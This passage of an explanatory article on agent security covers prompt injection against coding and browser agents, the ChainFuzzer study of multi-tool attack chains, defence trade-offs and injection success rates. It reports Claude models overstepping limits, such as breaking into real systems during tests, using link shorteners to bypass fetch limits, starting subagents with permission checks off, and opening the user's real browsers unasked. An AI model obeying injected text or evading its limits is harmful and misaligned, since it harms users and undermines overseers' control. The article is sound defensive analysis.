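5. The agent enlarges the review text, reloads the page and runs the tests. They pass, because no test covers the heading.

Both tools worked as intended. The browser returned what was on the page, and the edit tool made a permitted change. The danger came from connecting them through a model that can mistake text on a page for a request from its user. This reviewer caused only a silly heading, but the same mistake could lead a model with other tools to send emails or issue refunds.

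Text can also do damage without containing an instruction. If the owner asks the agent to add a supplier's phone number to the contact page, the agent may copy a false number from a website. The harm can also come much later if an agent saves part of a page in its progress notes, because the next agent would read that text as the first agent's own work.

### ChainFuzzer

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for weaknesses of this kind in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. In its main example, an agent searches for a software patch, downloads it, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for someone who wants a bug fixed, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's machine.

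Their software first searched the tools' code for risky operations that a tool's input could influence, such as running a command or querying a database, and found 199 tools with such operations. It then looked for tools that could supply that input, either directly or through something saved earlier. Finally, it tried the resulting chains on the running applications, using GPT-5.1 as the model.

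It confirmed 365 weaknesses in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of them. Outside content triggered 140 of the weaknesses, which matter most to a shop owner who runs an agent privately. A malicious user's own messages triggered the other 225, which matter to a company whose agent takes requests from the public. Since there are more weaknesses than risky tools, some must end at the same tool, so restricting one tool could remove several.

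The study shows that these weaknesses exist, but not how often ordinary use would expose them. Wu and colleagues revised each request until the agent followed the intended chain five times in a row. Before revision, the requests for a sample of 200 chains led the agent through the whole chain in only 27% of runs.

The model's own refusals offered limited protection. On 100 of the confirmed weaknesses, 18.2% of attack attempts succeeded with the original malicious input, and 88.6% succeeded after the researchers varied its form.

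### Accidents without an attacker

An agent can cause the same kinds of damage by mistake. Before a test, it might empty the orders table without realizing that the project's settings file points to the live database. It might test the checkout on the live shop and charge a real card. Or it might run a command to delete old screenshots from the wrong folder and remove the product photos as well. These mistakes involve no hostile text for a filter to catch, and version control would restore only the files it tracks.

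Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact from this and the other cases it had found. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders can't tell whether an approval step would have prevented the submission.

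Anthropic considers that case much less severe than the ones in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In those incidents, Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into three organisations' real systems. According to the company's later alignment assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An agent's belief that it is working on a test copy is therefore a poor safeguard. Keeping the live database's password off the machine where the agent runs is much safer.

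### What the defences cost

| Defence | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools by default | Someone has to grant write access for each repair | A bad edit once the agent has access |
| Approval for irreversible actions | The agent waits, and people may stop reading the requests | A person approves a harmful action that looks normal |
| Disposable browser profiles and test accounts | Setup and upkeep, and some faults appear only with real data | The agent reaches the real browser another way |
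| Limits on reachable sites | Pages that rely on other services may break | Hostile text on a permitted site |
| Keeping untrusted text away from tools with side effects | The agent loses details it may need | A false value in the data that gets through |

Approval works best when requests are rare and specific. If a long task brings 60 requests and each takes ten seconds to read, the owner would need ten minutes to read them all and will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Asking only about refunds, emails and deletions might reduce that to two requests. Each request also has to show the effect of the action. "Run `cleanup.js`" reveals very little, but "Delete 12,480 orders from the live database" would alert almost anyone. The harness should determine the number of orders and which database is affected without relying on the agent, which may be wrong about both.

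For browser checks, the developer ryanvale (2026), in *當 coding agent 會操作瀏覽器，E2E 測試就不再只是測試*, a post in Chinese, combines several of these defences. The post's example happens to be a discount code at a checkout. Adapted to the shop, its policy might look like this:

```yaml
site: preview copy, new for each task
account: test customer with no staff rights
reachable: [preview.shop.example, test-payments.example]
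ask_first: [send_email, issue_refund, delete_record]
browser_profile: delete after the task
```

Written limits give no protection until the harness or the network enforces them. ryanvale therefore suggests testing them by ending the login halfway through a task, having the agent try a site that isn't on the list, or refusing one of its actions. The agent should stop each time rather than look for a workaround.

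Agents sometimes look for ways around their limits. Anthropic's October report lists unintended actions by Claude, including using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The Fable 5.1 system card also describes very rare cases in which the model started subagents with permission checks switched off. A limit on reachable sites should therefore apply to the whole machine's network connection, not just to one tool, and the agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions.

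A disposable browser profile has the same weakness if the agent also has a shell. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, asked Claude Code to find the cause of a stray scrollbar and left the room. When he came back, he saw it open a window in his regular Firefox, and later one in Safari, though he had never told it to use browser automation. Running the agent on a separate virtual machine, with none of the user's logins, would remove this weakness but require more setup.

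Keeping untrusted text away from the editing tools is the most thorough defence against injected instructions, but also the most restrictive. One agent could read the shop's pages with no other tools and return only fixed fields:

```json
{ "total": 45.00, "apply_button_visible": true, "console_errors": 0 }
```

The agent that edits files sees only these values. No field holds free text, so the reviewer's sentence about the heading can't reach the agent. The same restriction would also have blocked the console message that led the agent to line 31 of `checkout.js` in the original repair, and the agent would have learned only that there was one error.

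Some milder versions keep more of the detail. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses "spotlighting" to set untrusted input apart from the rest of the prompt. This works only if the model treats that input as information rather than as a request. Wu and colleagues recommend that the software track where each value came from and block any untrusted value from becoming, say, a database query. That rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but they didn't test how well it works or how much legitimate work it would block.

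### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

Anthropic's September 2026 system card has some of the most detailed recent figures. The company built 110 browser environments, each with an attack that the agent was certain to encounter, and made ten attempts in each. A program checked whether the attack had worked. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, first without safeguards and then with "auto mode".

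Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, has two layers. One inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks dangerous tool calls before they run.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
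| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Finding no breaches in 110 environments is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of environments, even for attacks just like these. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on Fable 5.1. An attacker who worked directly against Fable 5.1 might have more success.

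Most of Fable 5.1's failures involved other models. When Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests are triggered, an older model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of the attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of those attempts and 0.9% of the rest. The two groups may have contained different kinds of attack, so the older models may not explain the whole gap.

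Adaptive attackers, which learn from earlier attempts, do much better. Anthropic reports testing coding agents against one built by the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts without safeguards and 12.8% with the layer that inspects tool results. Even with that layer, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. All the successes without safeguards came through the older model that answers in Fable 5.1's place.

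That test is deliberately harsh because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and 200 attempts might get them noticed. The 12.8% figure also excludes auto mode's second layer, which might have blocked some of the resulting tool calls. I would treat the browser result as measuring protection against known attacks and the coding result as closer to a worst case. An agent that reads web pages and edits code could face either kind of attack.

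Browser agents from different companies are hard to compare. When VentureBeat looked at the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in June 2026, only Anthropic's included a browser test. OpenAI has since published results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

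Gray Swan's own benchmark compares models from different companies, though it covers coding, tool use and operating programs through the screen rather than browser agents specifically. In the results Anthropic published, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. Against most of the others, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time.

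### What the defences may still miss

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode independently. That holds for an attack that looks suspicious both when the agent reads it and when the agent acts on it, but some attacks would look normal at both points. The supplier's false phone number contains no instruction to detect, and adding a number to a contact page is what the owner asked for. Only checking the number against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as an old invoice, would expose it.

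According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so it makes sense to limit an agent's permissions on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. For example, an agent that reads customer reviews doesn't need access to customers' addresses or the power to issue refunds. If a task requires all three, the owner can split it between agents and approve each refund personally.
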